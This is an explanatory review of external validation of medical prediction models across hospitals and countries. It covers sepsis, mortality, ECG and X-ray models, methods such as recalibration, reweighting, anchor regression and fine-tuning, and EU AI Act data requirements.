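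The model may have learned to predict pancreatic cancer from signs of any earlier cancer, because Taiwanese patients with the disease could have had another cancer before it, while the comparison patients had no cancer of any kind. Those signs would be less useful at Stanford, where patients without pancreatic cancer may have other cancers.

The tenfold difference in recorded lipid disorders between two American regions suggests that diagnoses depend on more than biology. To test the explanation more fairly, researchers could pre-train identical models in Taiwan and at Stanford for all eight outcomes, with the same number of labels and the same kinds of input.

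Sun and colleagues' results also hint that records matter as much as biology. Their model, trained on patients from both countries, predicted 11 cancers and cardiovascular diseases a year ahead. With specificity fixed at 99%, its sensitivity was above 70% in Taiwan and above 40% in the United States. Prevalence alone would not produce this gap. The larger number of Taiwanese patients in the training data may have contributed. Taiwan's single insurer may have too, since American patients can have important diagnoses in records that the researchers never received.

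### A Swedish heart model in the United States and Taiwan

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity directly, so a model that reads ECGs doesn't need codes translated between health systems. This makes it a better test of whether biological patterns learned in one system hold in another. Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, trained a neural network on 262,554 ECGs from one Swedish region to predict whether a person will die suddenly from a heart problem within a year. The aim is to find people who might benefit from an implanted defibrillator, a device that stops dangerous heart rhythms with a shock.

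The researchers tested the model on other Swedish patients, patients of a health system in San Diego, and patients at National Taiwan University Hospital, which also supplied the Taipei intensive-care records. They did not adjust the model for either foreign group. All the patients were under 80.

| Place | Outcome | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Sudden cardiac death, from death certificates | 0.872 | 0.843–0.899 |
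| Sweden | Diagnosis of a dangerous heart rhythm | 0.717 | 0.676–0.756 |
| United States | Diagnosis of a dangerous heart rhythm | 0.822 | 0.812–0.831 |
| Taiwan | Cardiac arrest caused by a heart rhythm, from case review | 0.767 | 0.706–0.823 |

The first, third and fourth rows each use a different outcome, so they do not show a steady decline with distance from Sweden. The American researchers' data did not include causes of death. The Taiwanese data came from a registry of people who arrived at the emergency department in cardiac arrest or went into cardiac arrest there. Staff had reviewed each case and traced 96 of 257 arrests to an abnormal heart rhythm. The researchers compared ECGs taken before those arrests, typically about a year earlier, with ECGs from 4,011 other emergency patients.

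Only the two middle rows share an outcome, and on that outcome the model did better in the United States than at home in Sweden. Obermeyer and colleagues think better recording is one reason, because American hospitals have strong financial incentives to look for dangerous heart rhythms and document them. At the same predicted risk, American patients were six times as likely as Swedish patients to have a dangerous rhythm diagnosed, so more of the model's correct predictions may have been counted as false alarms in Sweden.

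Random gaps in recording alone would not explain the difference. Suppose 3.8% of Swedish patients had a dangerous rhythm, as in the American data, and hospitals recorded a random sixth of them. The missed patients would make up only about 3% of those counted as healthy, and an AUROC of 0.82 would fall to 0.81, not 0.72. Either the recording must differ non-randomly, or the patients must differ. Some Swedish patients at the highest risk may die before anyone records the rhythm. The researchers also found that predicted risks were more spread out in the United States, which makes patients easier to rank.

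In the Taiwanese registry, the model's AUROC for arrests from other causes, such as lung disease or stroke, was only 0.582. It should have been higher if the model simply detected poor health. This is good evidence that the ECG pattern relates to heart rhythm in Taiwan as well as in Sweden, although 96 cases leave a wide margin of error.

Neither foreign test can confirm the model's risk estimates. The threshold that selected the riskiest 2.2% of Swedish ECGs selected 3.4% of the American ones, and about a quarter of those patients had a dangerous rhythm within a year. But the model predicts sudden death, and the American records do not show who died of it. In Taiwan, the researchers chose how many comparison patients to include, so the share of arrests in the data does not reflect the rate in the population.

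## US intensive-care models in Germany, South Korea and China

Researchers seldom test an intensive-care model outside the hospitals that supplied its training data, and even less often test it in another country. For *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (2025), Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues searched for studies up to December 2023 that used machine learning to predict an intensive-care patient's sudden decline, such as death or the start of sepsis. They found 572, of which only 84 included external validation. Of those 84 studies, 77 used American data for training, testing or both, 15 used Chinese data, 15 European, four South Korean and two Taiwanese.

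External validation is becoming more common. Of the studies published in 2018, 2 of 28 included it, compared with 32 of 134 in 2022. On average, AUROC was 0.037 lower at the new hospital, with a 95% interval of 0.027 to 0.052. A model with an AUROC of 0.85 at the hospital where it was trained might therefore score about 0.81 at a new one.

### What the average loss hides

Individual results ranged from an AUROC loss of 0.391 to a gain of 0.140. AUROC fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%, so the median loss must have been close to 0.05. The average loss is smaller, probably because the statistical method gave less weight to extreme results and small studies.

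The average is also weak evidence of what happens when a model moves between countries. Of the 84 studies, 36 used only MIMIC and eICU data, so they tested models only within the United States. Only 14 studies used neither database, too few for Rockenschaub and colleagues to compare losses by data source. Researchers who test a model elsewhere may also have designed it to work elsewhere, in which case models that were not tested elsewhere would lose more.

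In the meta-analysis, models that predict death lost about as much performance as models that predict other outcomes. But King and colleagues found that predictions of death held up much better than predictions of diagnoses after the move from Boston to eICU. They used the same models for both outcomes, whereas the meta-analysis compares different models at different hospitals, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

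AUROC can also miss practical failures. Rockenschaub and colleagues cite a 2019 sepsis competition in which AUROC fell only slightly at a new hospital. The organisers also used a score that rewarded alerts from 12 hours before sepsis began to 3 hours after. The models scored worse on this measure at the new hospital than if they had made no predictions.

Models perform unevenly even when moved between American hospitals. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, trained a simple model of in-hospital death at each of the ten eICU hospitals with the most stays and tested it at the others. They used 1,631 stays per hospital so that the amount of data could not affect the comparison. AUROC fell by a median of 0.018, but it fell by more than 0.065 in a quarter of the comparisons and rose by more than 0.032 in another quarter. Some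 of this spread is due to chance, because each model's test at its own hospital used only about 163 stays, which would include 6 to 15 deaths at typical death rates.

At the new hospital, the models usually overestimated risk for high-risk patients and underestimated it for low-risk ones. The share of deaths that the models missed also differed between racial groups, typically by about 9 percentage points. They missed a larger share among minority patients in some transfers and among majority patients in others. It was not possible to tell from the changes in AUROC which transfers had this racial gap.

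### A sepsis model from Boston in Berlin

One of the few large tests in Germany took place at the Charité, a university hospital in Berlin. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues applied a neural network trained on MIMIC-IV to eight of the hospital's intensive-care units without further training. Every hour, the model uses vital signs, blood results and other measurements to estimate the risk that sepsis will begin within six hours. It also receives a marker for each missing measurement.

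| | Boston | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care stays | 67,056 | 40,132 |
| Sepsis (%) | 5.6 | 10.3 |
| Patients without sepsis: on drugs to raise blood pressure (%) | 12 | 38 |
| Patients without sepsis: on a ventilator (%) | 31 | 31 |
| Patients with sepsis: at least three days of antibiotics (%) | 74 | 100 |
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| AUROC with matched end points | about 0.78 | about 0.67 |

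Sepsis was almost twice as common in Berlin, but prevalence alone does not change AUROC. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers handled patients without sepsis. A septic patient's data end when sepsis begins, but the other patients' data need a different end point. Researchers can follow these patients until they leave (or for seven days, the limit in this study), or they can match end points by cutting each record off at the time when a randomly chosen septic patient developed sepsis.

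Patients about to leave intensive care are usually stable and easy to recognise as low-risk. Matching removed many of the hours just before discharge, which lowered the Boston AUROC by 0.06 but barely changed the Berlin result, so the gap between the hospitals shrank from 0.17 to 0.11. Do and colleagues still prefer the unmatched figures, because in practice a model would monitor patients until they leave.

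The Berlin AUROC also depended on how the researchers evaluated the model. It was 0.61 when they used only the prediction made six hours before the end point, and roughly 0.75 when they used each patient's highest score and matched the end points.

The gap of 0.11 is not unusual for this kind of model. In earlier tests with a six-hour horizon, the performance of models trained on MIMIC-IV fell by 0.07 in Bern, 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.10 in the American hospitals of eICU. The drop in the American hospitals was larger than those in Switzerland and the Netherlands and nearly as large as the one in Berlin, so crossing a border does not seem to be the main problem.

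The definition of sepsis also changed. The Boston labels followed Sepsis-3, but the Berlin data had no culture results, so the researchers required antibiotics on at least three consecutive days. About a quarter of Boston's septic patients had fewer than three days of antibiotics and would not have met the Berlin rule. A Berlin patient who died on the second day of treatment could not count as septic, so the rule may have excluded some of the most obvious cases.

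The patients without sepsis probably differed as well. They were three times as likely to receive drugs that raise blood pressure in Berlin as in Boston, so more of them may have resembled septic patients, which is called a spectrum effect. The alerts fit this explanation. At a threshold that gave 80% sensitivity, patients with sepsis were above the threshold for 70% of their hours in Boston and 74% in Berlin, while patients without sepsis were above it for 25% in Boston and 55% in Berlin. Even with a four-hour mute after each alert, a patient without sepsis would trigger one about every 7 hours in Berlin and every 17 hours in Boston.

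Two other results suggest that the model had learned patterns specific to Boston. Do and colleagues tested how well it could predict sepsis up to 100 hours ahead, when few useful signs should be present. Its AUROC stayed well above chance in Boston but fell towards 0.5 in Berlin. The neural network also beat logistic regression in every Boston comparison, but logistic regression sometimes matched or beat it in Berlin. The markers for missing measurements could be one cause, since they show which tests staff order and when. A model trained in Berlin would have helped show how much of the loss was avoidable, but the study did not include one.

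The model's risk estimates were less of a problem after the researchers recalibrated them on Berlin patients. The Brier score was between 0.04 and 0.09, depending on the evaluation method. For comparison, predicting a 10.3% risk for every patient would give a score of 0.092 when each patient counts once.

### ELDER-ICU and three ways to update a model

ELDER-ICU predicts death in hospital among intensive-care patients aged 65 or over. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter validation and updating of the ELDER-ICU model for severity assessment*, tested it at 12 centres in the United States, Austria, South Korea and China. The AUROC was between 0.804 and 0.864 in the American and Austrian groups, 0.753 in South Korea and 0.698 in China.

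The researchers then compared recalibration, incremental training and retraining. For recalibration they used two methods. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, to local patients:

logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

Here p is the original risk and p′ the corrected one. Intercept recalibration is the special case in which b is 1. A b below 1 pulls extreme predictions towards the middle. In Singh's transfers between American hospitals, the median b was 0.85. With b at 0.85 and a at zero, a predicted risk of 90% becomes 87%, and a risk of 2% becomes 3.5%.

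Isotonic regression allows a correction of any shape, as long as a higher score never gets a lower risk. Suppose a hospital sorts its patients into five equal groups by predicted risk, from lowest to highest, and their actual death rates are 2%, 6%, 4%, 15% and 30%. The third group's death rate is lower than the second's, so the method merges the two groups and gives both a risk of 5%. The method's flexibility is useful when errors vary across the range of risk, but it needs more local patients than Platt scaling to avoid fitting chance variation.

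Both methods improved calibration across the centres. Like intercept recalibration, neither could repair the low AUROCs in Asia.

Incremental training, a form of fine-tuning, improved performance at most centres. Retraining, which normally means fitting the model again from the start, raised the AUROC by 0.066 in South Korea and 0.076 in China. These gains imply final values of about 0.82 and 0.77.

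*Predicting readmission or death after discharge from the ICU* (2023) reports a similar gain for a different model, tested on 10,052 admissions at a new site. Retraining raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.79. The original risk predictions were poorly calibrated, and isotonic regression corrected them.

Some of ELDER-ICU's most influential inputs depend on local practice, which may explain why retraining helped. They include ventilator use and code status, which records limits on treatment such as a decision not to resuscitate. If doctors in one country record such decisions only in the last hours of life and doctors in another record them on admission, the same entry implies very different risks.

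The outcome may also differ, because some patients in China leave hospital "not cured" and count as survivors, as in the Zhejiang database. Suppose a model has a true AUROC of 0.85 and, of every 100 patients, 10 die in hospital and 8 die at home after discharge. If the 8 have the same range of scores as the 10, the measured AUROC is (82 × 0.85 + 8 × 0.5) / 90, or 0.82. If all 8 had higher scores than everyone who died in hospital, the measured AUROC would be 0.77. Deaths at home on this scale could explain part of ELDER-ICU's low AUROC in China, but not all of it.

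### Separating case mix from a faulty model

A model's AUROC may be lower at a new hospital because the patients there are harder to rank by risk, which can happen even if all its risk estimates are correct. It may also be lower because the model learned links between measurements and outcomes that do not hold there. Retraining can help with the second problem but may do little about the first.

The spread of predicted risks shows how hard the patients are to rank. If everyone has a risk near 10%, no model can separate them well using the same information. The AUROC that a hospital should expect if the predicted risks are correct is

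Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ (1 − pⱼ) cᵢⱼ / Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ (1 − pⱼ)

where i and j are different patients, and cᵢⱼ is 1 if patient i has the higher risk, 0.5 if the risks are equal and 0 otherwise. Each pair counts in proportion to the chance that i has the outcome and j does not. The following table applies the formula to two invented hospitals.

| Predicted risk | Patients at home | Patients at new hospital |
|---|---|---|
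| 50% | 100 | 20 |
| 10% | 400 | 780 |
| 2% | 500 | 200 |
| Expected cases | 100 | 92 |
| Expected AUROC | 0.81 | 0.62 |

The disease is almost equally common at both hospitals and every risk estimate is correct, yet the AUROC falls by 0.19. The narrow range of risk among the new hospital's patients would explain an observed AUROC near 0.62, but a value of 0.55 would mean that something else is also lowering performance. The calculation only works if the model's outputs are calibrated risks. The Berlin model, for example, used class weights during training, so its developers would have to recalibrate it on data from the setting where it was developed before applying the formula.

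The spread of risks can also increase, as it did for the Swedish heart model in San Diego.

As another check, researchers combine the two groups of records, remove the hospital's name and train a second model to predict which hospital each patient came from. An AUROC near 0.5 means that the recorded characteristics are similar, so a drop in the original model's performance must have another cause. An AUROC near 1 means that the groups hardly overlap.

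A high value does not prove that case mix caused the drop, because the second model may distinguish hospitals by a trivial detail such as how staff round temperature readings. Significance tests have a similar weakness, because with enough patients even a difference too small to affect predictions will be significant. Singh and colleagues used such a test to check whether patients at two hospitals could have come from the same population, and found significant differences in demographic data, vital signs and laboratory results.

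Reweighting measures how much the differences matter. If m is the second model's estimate of the chance that a patient came from the new hospital, each home patient gets the weight

w = [m / (1 − m)] × (number of home patients / number of new patients)

If a type of patient makes up 10% of the home group and 30% of the new group, each home patient of that type gets a weight of 3. Researchers then recalculate the original model's AUROC on the weighted home patients. Suppose the AUROC was 0.85 at home and 0.70 at the new hospital, and reweighting lowers the home figure to 0.80. Differences in recorded case mix account for 0.05 of the 0.15 drop. The other 0.10 comes from different relationships between measurements and outcomes, different definitions, or aspects of illness that nobody recorded.

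Reweighting becomes unreliable when the home hospital has few patients like those at the new one. Suppose 20 of 1,000 home patients belong to a type that makes up half of the new hospital's patients. Each of the 20 gets a weight of 25, and each of the others gets about 0.5. The reweighted result is only about as precise as one from 78 equally weighted patients. The method also requires patient records from both hospitals, which are easier to get when one of the datasets is public.

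Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend a more direct comparison, with a model trained only on the new hospital's patients. That model's performance is an estimate of how well any model could do there with the available data. Retraining ELDER-ICU provides this comparison.

In South Korea, the retrained ELDER-ICU performed within the range of its results at the American and Austrian centres, so the patients there were probably not much harder to rank by risk. In China, it remained at least 0.03 below that range. Retraining closed most of the gap with the weakest Western result, and the rest could come from patients who were harder to rank, poorer records or deaths at home.

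A local model is an imperfect benchmark. It can look too good if researchers test it on patients who too closely resemble those in its training data, and too poor if the hospital has few patients to train it on. The amount of local data needed depends on the task and the model.

### A heart-injury model that improved in eICU

A rise in AUROC needs explaining as much as a fall does. In *Interpretable gradient boosting machine model for predicting in-hospital mortality*, Chen, Yuan and Ma (2026) built a model for patients with heart injury from sepsis. They trained it on MIMIC-IV and tested it on eICU and on patients from their own hospital in Urumqi, in north-western China.

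| | Boston | eICU | Urumqi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the dataset | 769 | 721 | 107 |
| Died in hospital (%) | 13.1 | 25.5 | 21.5 |
| AUROC | 0.751 | 0.924 | 0.703 |
| 95% interval | 0.614–0.867 | 0.891–0.952 | 0.573–0.841 |
| Brier score | 0.112 | 0.094 | 0.156 |
| Brier score if everyone gets the dataset's average risk | 0.114 | 0.190 | 0.169 |

The rise of 0.173 in eICU is larger than any gain in the meta-analysis. The Brier scores follow the same odd pattern. In Boston, where the model was trained, its predictions were barely better than assigning every patient a risk of 13.1%, but in eICU its error was half that of the equivalent guess.

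Chen and colleagues offer two explanations: eICU's data are more complete, and its higher death rate makes the patients easier to separate. Better data could help, though eICU also has large gaps. The second explanation does not work as stated, because a higher death rate alone leaves AUROC unchanged. A higher death rate would help only if risk also varied more between patients, for example if eICU contained more patients who were either close to death or clearly recovering.

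The Boston result is also less certain than it looks. Chen and colleagues describe a test set of 20% of the Boston patients, which would be about 154 people with 20 deaths. But the sensitivity, specificity and accuracy they report match a group of 61 patients, 22 of whom died. If that was the test set, its death rate was 36%, compared with about 13% in the full Boston dataset. A test on so few patients is imprecise, but the intervals for Boston and eICU do not overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise.

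The Boston data also appear to contain errors. The median red blood cell count of 14.5 and the median haematocrit (the percentage of blood volume made up of red cells) of 12 are implausible for a typical patient. The figures would suit two other blood measurements, red cell distribution width and haemoglobin respectively, so the researchers may have extracted the wrong columns.

High blood pressure and diabetes also lower the model's predicted risk of death. In Boston, 85% of survivors had a record of high blood pressure, compared with 61% of those who died. Chen and colleagues suggest biological reasons, such as a heart already adapted to high pressure. Incomplete coding is another possible explanation, since staff may focus less on old conditions in patients who die quickly.

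Neither the red cell count nor these old conditions can explain the model's high AUROC in eICU. A simpler version uses only age, albumin, a liver enzyme and two severity-of-illness scores, and its AUROC was still 0.922 in eICU, compared with 0.789 in Boston and 0.663 in Urumqi. The cause must lie in the remaining inputs, the selection of patients or the Boston test.

A model trained and tested on separate groups of eICU patients would help to narrow this down. If it also scored about 0.92, the eICU patients would be easier to rank with the available data. If it scored much lower, the researchers would have reason to look for an error, such as an input that reveals the outcome. A quicker check would be to test each severity score alone in eICU, since the better of the two had an AUROC of 0.713 in Boston.

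The Urumqi result is inconclusive. Only 23 patients died there, and the interval is wide enough to include both a serious loss of performance and an improvement over Boston.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk AI systems to consider where their data come from. Under Article 10, the data they use to train, validate and test these systems must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. As far as that purpose requires, the data must also take account of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system.

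The Act applies to medical AI through the EU's existing medical device laws. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that those laws require an outside body to assess, or a safety component of such a device. Most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment needs this assessment, so a commercial sepsis alert would normally count as high-risk. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028.

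Article 10 sets no minimum AUROC and does not require European training data. A developer could train a model on Boston patients but would have to address how a German hospital differs. Rockenschaub and colleagues argue that a model intended for Germany needs testing at a range of German institutions. The Berlin study covered two sites of one university hospital.

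## Training on patients from several hospitals

A model trained at one hospital can learn patterns that no other hospital shares, such as which patients its doctors choose to test. When the training data come from several hospitals, learning a pattern found in only one of them reduces the loss less than learning a pattern found in all of them. A model trained on pooled data should therefore rely more on links between measurements and outcomes that also hold at a new hospital.

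*From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on 334,812 intensive-care stays from Amsterdam, Bern, eICU and MIMIC-IV. The researchers trained neural networks to predict death, acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) and sepsis. Models trained on one database lost up to about 0.2 AUROC when tested on another, and the largest loss occurred when a kidney-injury model trained on Amsterdam data was tested on eICU. The researchers then trained models on three databases at a time and tested them on the fourth. For each task, the table shows the databases where locally trained models had the lowest and highest AUROC.

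| Task and test database | Trained on the same database | Trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Death, Bern | 0.842 | 0.791 |
| Death, Boston | 0.861 | 0.833 |
| Kidney injury, Bern | 0.826 | 0.683 |
| Kidney injury, Amsterdam | 0.885 | 0.856 |
| Sepsis, eICU | 0.741 | 0.711 |
| Sepsis, Boston | 0.816 | 0.787 |

The pooled models usually did about as well as the best model trained on a single outside database. This is useful because a hospital cannot tell in advance which outside database would suit it. But the pooled models did not do as well as models trained locally, and they failed badly for kidney injury in Bern.

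Pooled models also tended to overestimate risk. In the mortality task, 5.5% of eICU patients died, compared with 8.7% of patients in the other three databases combined. A model that learned the combined rate would overestimate deaths in eICU by more than half, unless its inputs explained the difference.

The researchers also tried five training methods designed to make models work at new hospitals, but none consistently improved performance. One method, which penalises differences in loss between databases, raised the AUROC for kidney injury from 0.683 to 0.754 in Bern but lowered it from 0.804 to 0.656 in eICU.

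### A pooled model and heart surgery in Amsterdam

A model trained on pooled data can still make errors that its overall AUROC does not explain. In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) studied a model that estimates a patient's risk of dying or returning to intensive care within seven days of leaving it. They trained it on patients from two Dutch teaching hospitals and tested it at a university hospital in Amsterdam. Its AUROC there was 0.711, slightly above the 0.697 and 0.705 of models trained at only one of the teaching hospitals. A model trained in Amsterdam reached 0.765.

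| Amsterdam patients | AUROC, local model | AUROC, pooled model | Actual rate | Average risk, pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.765 | 0.711 | 5.9% | 8.1% |
| After heart surgery | 0.773 | 0.759 | 2.2% | 6.8% |
| Others | 0.681 | 0.666 | 9.2% | 9.3% |

Within each group, the pooled model ranked patients almost as well as the local one. Most of the overall gap between the two models must therefore come from comparing heart surgery patients with other patients. Heart surgery patients did very well in Amsterdam. One of the teaching hospitals does not perform heart surgery, and at the other, 4.3% of these patients died or returned, about twice the Amsterdam rate.

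The pooled model overestimated risk threefold for heart surgery patients, while its average prediction for the other patients was almost exactly right. Intercept recalibration would lower every patient's predicted risk, which would make the predictions for the other patients too low. Amsterdam would need a separate correction for heart surgery patients.

### Nine databases on three continents

A much larger study, *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2026), used data from about 400,000 patients in nine databases from the United States, Europe and China. The researchers built models to predict kidney injury within 48 hours, circulatory failure within 8 hours, and future levels of lactate and creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail.

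The study defines circulatory failure as high lactate together with blood pressure that is low or needs drugs to support it. This definition requires a lactate test, so the data cover only some patients. The table compares the share of patients covered with the event rate, which is the share of hourly predictions that were followed by circulatory failure, not the share of patients who had it.

| Database | Patients | Patients with usable data | Event rate |
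|---|---|---|---|
| Salzburg | 21,403 | 93% | 3.9% |
| Zhejiang children's hospital | 12,565 | 82% | 1.2% |
| Bern | 33,586 | 74% | 5.2% |
| Zigong, China (suspected infection) | 2,583 | 72% | 4.6% |
| Boston, 2008–2022 | 65,204 | 46% | 13.2% |
| Amsterdam | 19,993 | 41% | 9.3% |
| Boston, 2001–2008 | 27,337 | 29% | 13.4% |
| eICU | 188,257 | 16% | 17.8% |
| Chicago area, 12 hospitals | 22,969 | 14% | 15.1% |

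Circulatory failure looks most common where the fewest patients have usable data, probably because some hospitals test lactate in nearly everyone, while others test it mainly in patients the staff are already worried about. Patients may also differ in severity, and the researchers used a looser definition for the two Chinese databases, which contain few blood pressure readings. Still, much of the fifteenfold range in event rates may reflect testing habits rather than illness.

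### How anchor regression works

Some relationships in hospital data are more stable than others. Londschien and colleagues give the example of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure in every hospital. They are also associated with death, because doctors give them to very sick patients, but the strength of that association depends on how readily a hospital uses them.

Anchor regression looks for relationships that hold across the training databases. For each observation i, let rᵢ be the actual value minus the predicted one. Ordinary regression minimises the sum of rᵢ². Anchor regression minimises

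Σₑ [ Σᵢ rᵢ² + (γ − 1) × (Σᵢ rᵢ)² / nₑ ]

Here e runs over the databases, i runs over the observations in each, and nₑ is the number of observations in database e. The setting γ is at least 1, and when γ = 1 the formula reduces to ordinary regression. Errors in opposite directions within a database cancel in the second sum, so the penalty is large only when a model's predictions for a database are too high or too low on average.

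Suppose two models make predictions for two databases with 100 observations each.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error in each database | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Average error, database 1 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Average error, database 2 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Total to minimise, γ = 1 | 50 | 54 |
| Total to minimise, γ = 4 | 104 | 60 |

Ordinary regression selects model A because it has the smaller squared error. With γ set to 4, anchor regression selects model B because its errors differ less between the databases.

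In theory, the method limits prediction error at new hospitals that differ from the training databases in the same ways as those databases differ from one another, but more strongly. A larger γ protects against larger differences. The guarantee applies to linear models and assumes that the outcome is equally hard to predict everywhere, which is not true of these databases. Londschien and colleagues also developed a version for boosted decision trees, but it has no comparable guarantee.

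### Results on unseen databases

The researchers treated six databases as typical of adult intensive care and made predictions for each one with a model trained on the other five. They expected the Chicago, Zhejiang and Zigong databases to differ most, so they used these only to test models trained on all six typical ones. The tests on the two Boston databases are not external validation, because each model had trained on the other Boston database.

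The tree version of anchor regression reduced the squared error of day-ahead creatinine predictions by about 1% in eICU, Bern, the older Boston data and Chicago, and by about 3% at the children's hospital. The linear version reduced it by 1% to 3% in Salzburg, Zigong and the children's hospital. For kidney injury, AUPRC improved by about 1% in some databases and 4% at the children's hospital.

A hospital might need many more patients to achieve these seemingly small gains by local training. Londschien and colleagues calculated how many patients a purely local model would need to match each outside model. In the best cases, such as eICU with the linear version, the anchor penalty roughly doubled that number. The children's hospital gained the most in percentage terms but little in equivalent local patients, because fewer than 100 were enough to match any outside model for creatinine.

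The benefit also depends on choosing γ well. The researchers selected it by leaving out one training database at a time, which usually gave a value between 1 and 4. These values were reasonable for typical databases but too small for the most unusual ones. A hospital with no labelled patients of its own could not check which value suits it, so it might not get the full benefit.

### When to use outside data

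A hospital with data on some of its own patients can use an outside model unchanged, refit it on that data, or train a new one. Londschien and colleagues compared these options by drawing groups of 25, 35, 50 and more patients from each target database, repeating the draws 20 times.

To refit a linear model, they minimised

Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢβ)² + α × ‖β − β₀‖²

Here yᵢ is the outcome and xᵢ the measurements for local observation i. The new weights are β, and the outside model's weights are β₀. A larger α keeps the new weights closer to the outside model's, so the local data change them less.

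For the tree models, refitting keeps the rules each tree uses to sort patients into groups and changes only the amount added to the prediction for each group. Suppose a tree in the outside model adds 0.3 for one group, while the estimate from local data is 0.5. If the old value has a weight of 0.6 and the local value 0.4, the refitted tree adds 0.38. Updating these amounts takes fewer patients than learning the rules.

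| Local patients | Best approach |
|---|---|
| Very few | Use the outside model unchanged |
| More, up to about 10,000–50,000 | Refit the outside model on local patients |
| Beyond about 10,000–50,000 | Train on local patients alone |

The range of 10,000 to 50,000 covers the four prediction tasks in all the typical databases except Salzburg, which was less like the others. Londschien and colleagues plot the point at which refitting starts to help but don't state its value.

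They also report that in those five databases, a purely local model needed about 1,500 to 15,000 patients to do as well as the unchanged outside model. Even with that many local patients, a refitted model is better than either, so the outside data are still worth keeping. At the children's hospital, a purely local model needed only about 100 patients to match the outside model in predicting lactate or creatinine.

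The upper limits are uncertain because few of the databases contain 50,000 patients and the researchers extrapolated the curves beyond their data. But the figures suggest that most hospitals would benefit from refitting. The Salzburg database gained about 2,400 patients a year. At that rate, a hospital would need 4 to 21 years to collect 10,000 to 50,000 patients, and by then its oldest records might no longer reflect its current practice.

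### Fine-tuning large models

Studies of neural networks pre-trained on intensive-care records fit this pattern fairly well. In *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*, Burger, Chopard and colleagues (2025) trained one on 650,000 stays from the United States, Europe and China. Londschien and colleagues report that, at hospitals outside its training data, it performed as well as a model trained on several thousand local patients. They also report that quadrupling the outside data helped about as much as doubling the local data.

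In *PULSE-ICU*, Jang, Yoon and Lee (2025) pre-trained a model on MIMIC-IV by hiding parts of patients' records and having the model fill them in. They then trained it on clinical tasks in Boston and tested it on other databases, where its average AUROC was only about 0.65 without further training. In Bern, fine-tuning on 1% of the labelled data (at most about 315 stays) raised the average to between 0.812 and 0.861, depending on which parts of the long records the model received.

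Part of that jump probably came from adapting to missing inputs rather than to new patients. The model was trained on 951 types of event in Boston, but the Bern data contained only 38. A model designed around those 38 might have lost less performance in Bern.

Jang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on 30% of the local data beat training from scratch on all of it, except in eICU. Thirty per cent of the Bern data is about 9,500 stays. The eICU dataset had 127,549 stays, well beyond the range in which Londschien and colleagues found outside data useful, so one would expect a smaller benefit there.

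In *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, Jagd, DeVries and Winther (2025) pre-trained a model on two databases, then fine-tuned it to predict death in a third. They compared it with the same kind of model trained from scratch on the same local stays. The table gives AUPRCs.

| Local database | 1,000 stays: pre-trained | 1,000 stays: from scratch | 9,000 stays: pre-trained | 9,000 stays: from scratch |
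|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 0.362 | 0.276 | 0.436 | 0.371 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.290 | 0.261 | 0.388 | 0.384 |
| eICU | 0.284 | 0.209 | 0.352 | 0.316 |

Pre-training helped most when few local stays were available. In eICU, the pre-trained model reached 0.339 with 5,000 stays, higher than the model without pre-training reached with 9,000. Only the eICU row tests a move to entirely new hospitals. All the pre-training data for that test came from Boston, so the result supports fine-tuning but doesn't show whether pooling data from several hospitals helps.

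How much of the model researchers update also matters. Jagd and colleagues found that updating only the final layer beat training from scratch with 1,000 eICU stays (0.254 against 0.209) but did worse with 5,000 (0.291 against 0.301). Updating the whole model was better at every size in the table, though it risks the forgetting seen in the transfers from Boston to eICU regions.

Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *ICare-DT*, tested a model in the opposite direction, from eICU to MIMIC-IV. Its forecasts of vital signs improved as it received more data from each patient's stay, and this held in 8 of 9 tests in Boston without refitting. But it beat a forecast based on the patient's last measured value in only one test and did worse in two. After the model was refitted in Boston, adding its summary of the patient to a standard tree model raised the AUROC for kidney injury by just 0.0035, because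 the large local dataset had left little for the neural network to add.

### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Pooling data from hospitals with different disease rates can teach a model to recognise the hospital. If pneumonia is common at hospital A and rare at hospital B, any sign that a scan came from A helps the model predict pneumonia, even if that sign has nothing to do with the patient's lungs.

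Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed this with 158,323 chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from a network in Indiana. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The researchers also used a broader definition of pneumonia for Mount Sinai, counting reports that mentioned it only as a possibility.

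They trained a neural network on images from Mount Sinai and NIH together.

| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH combined | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

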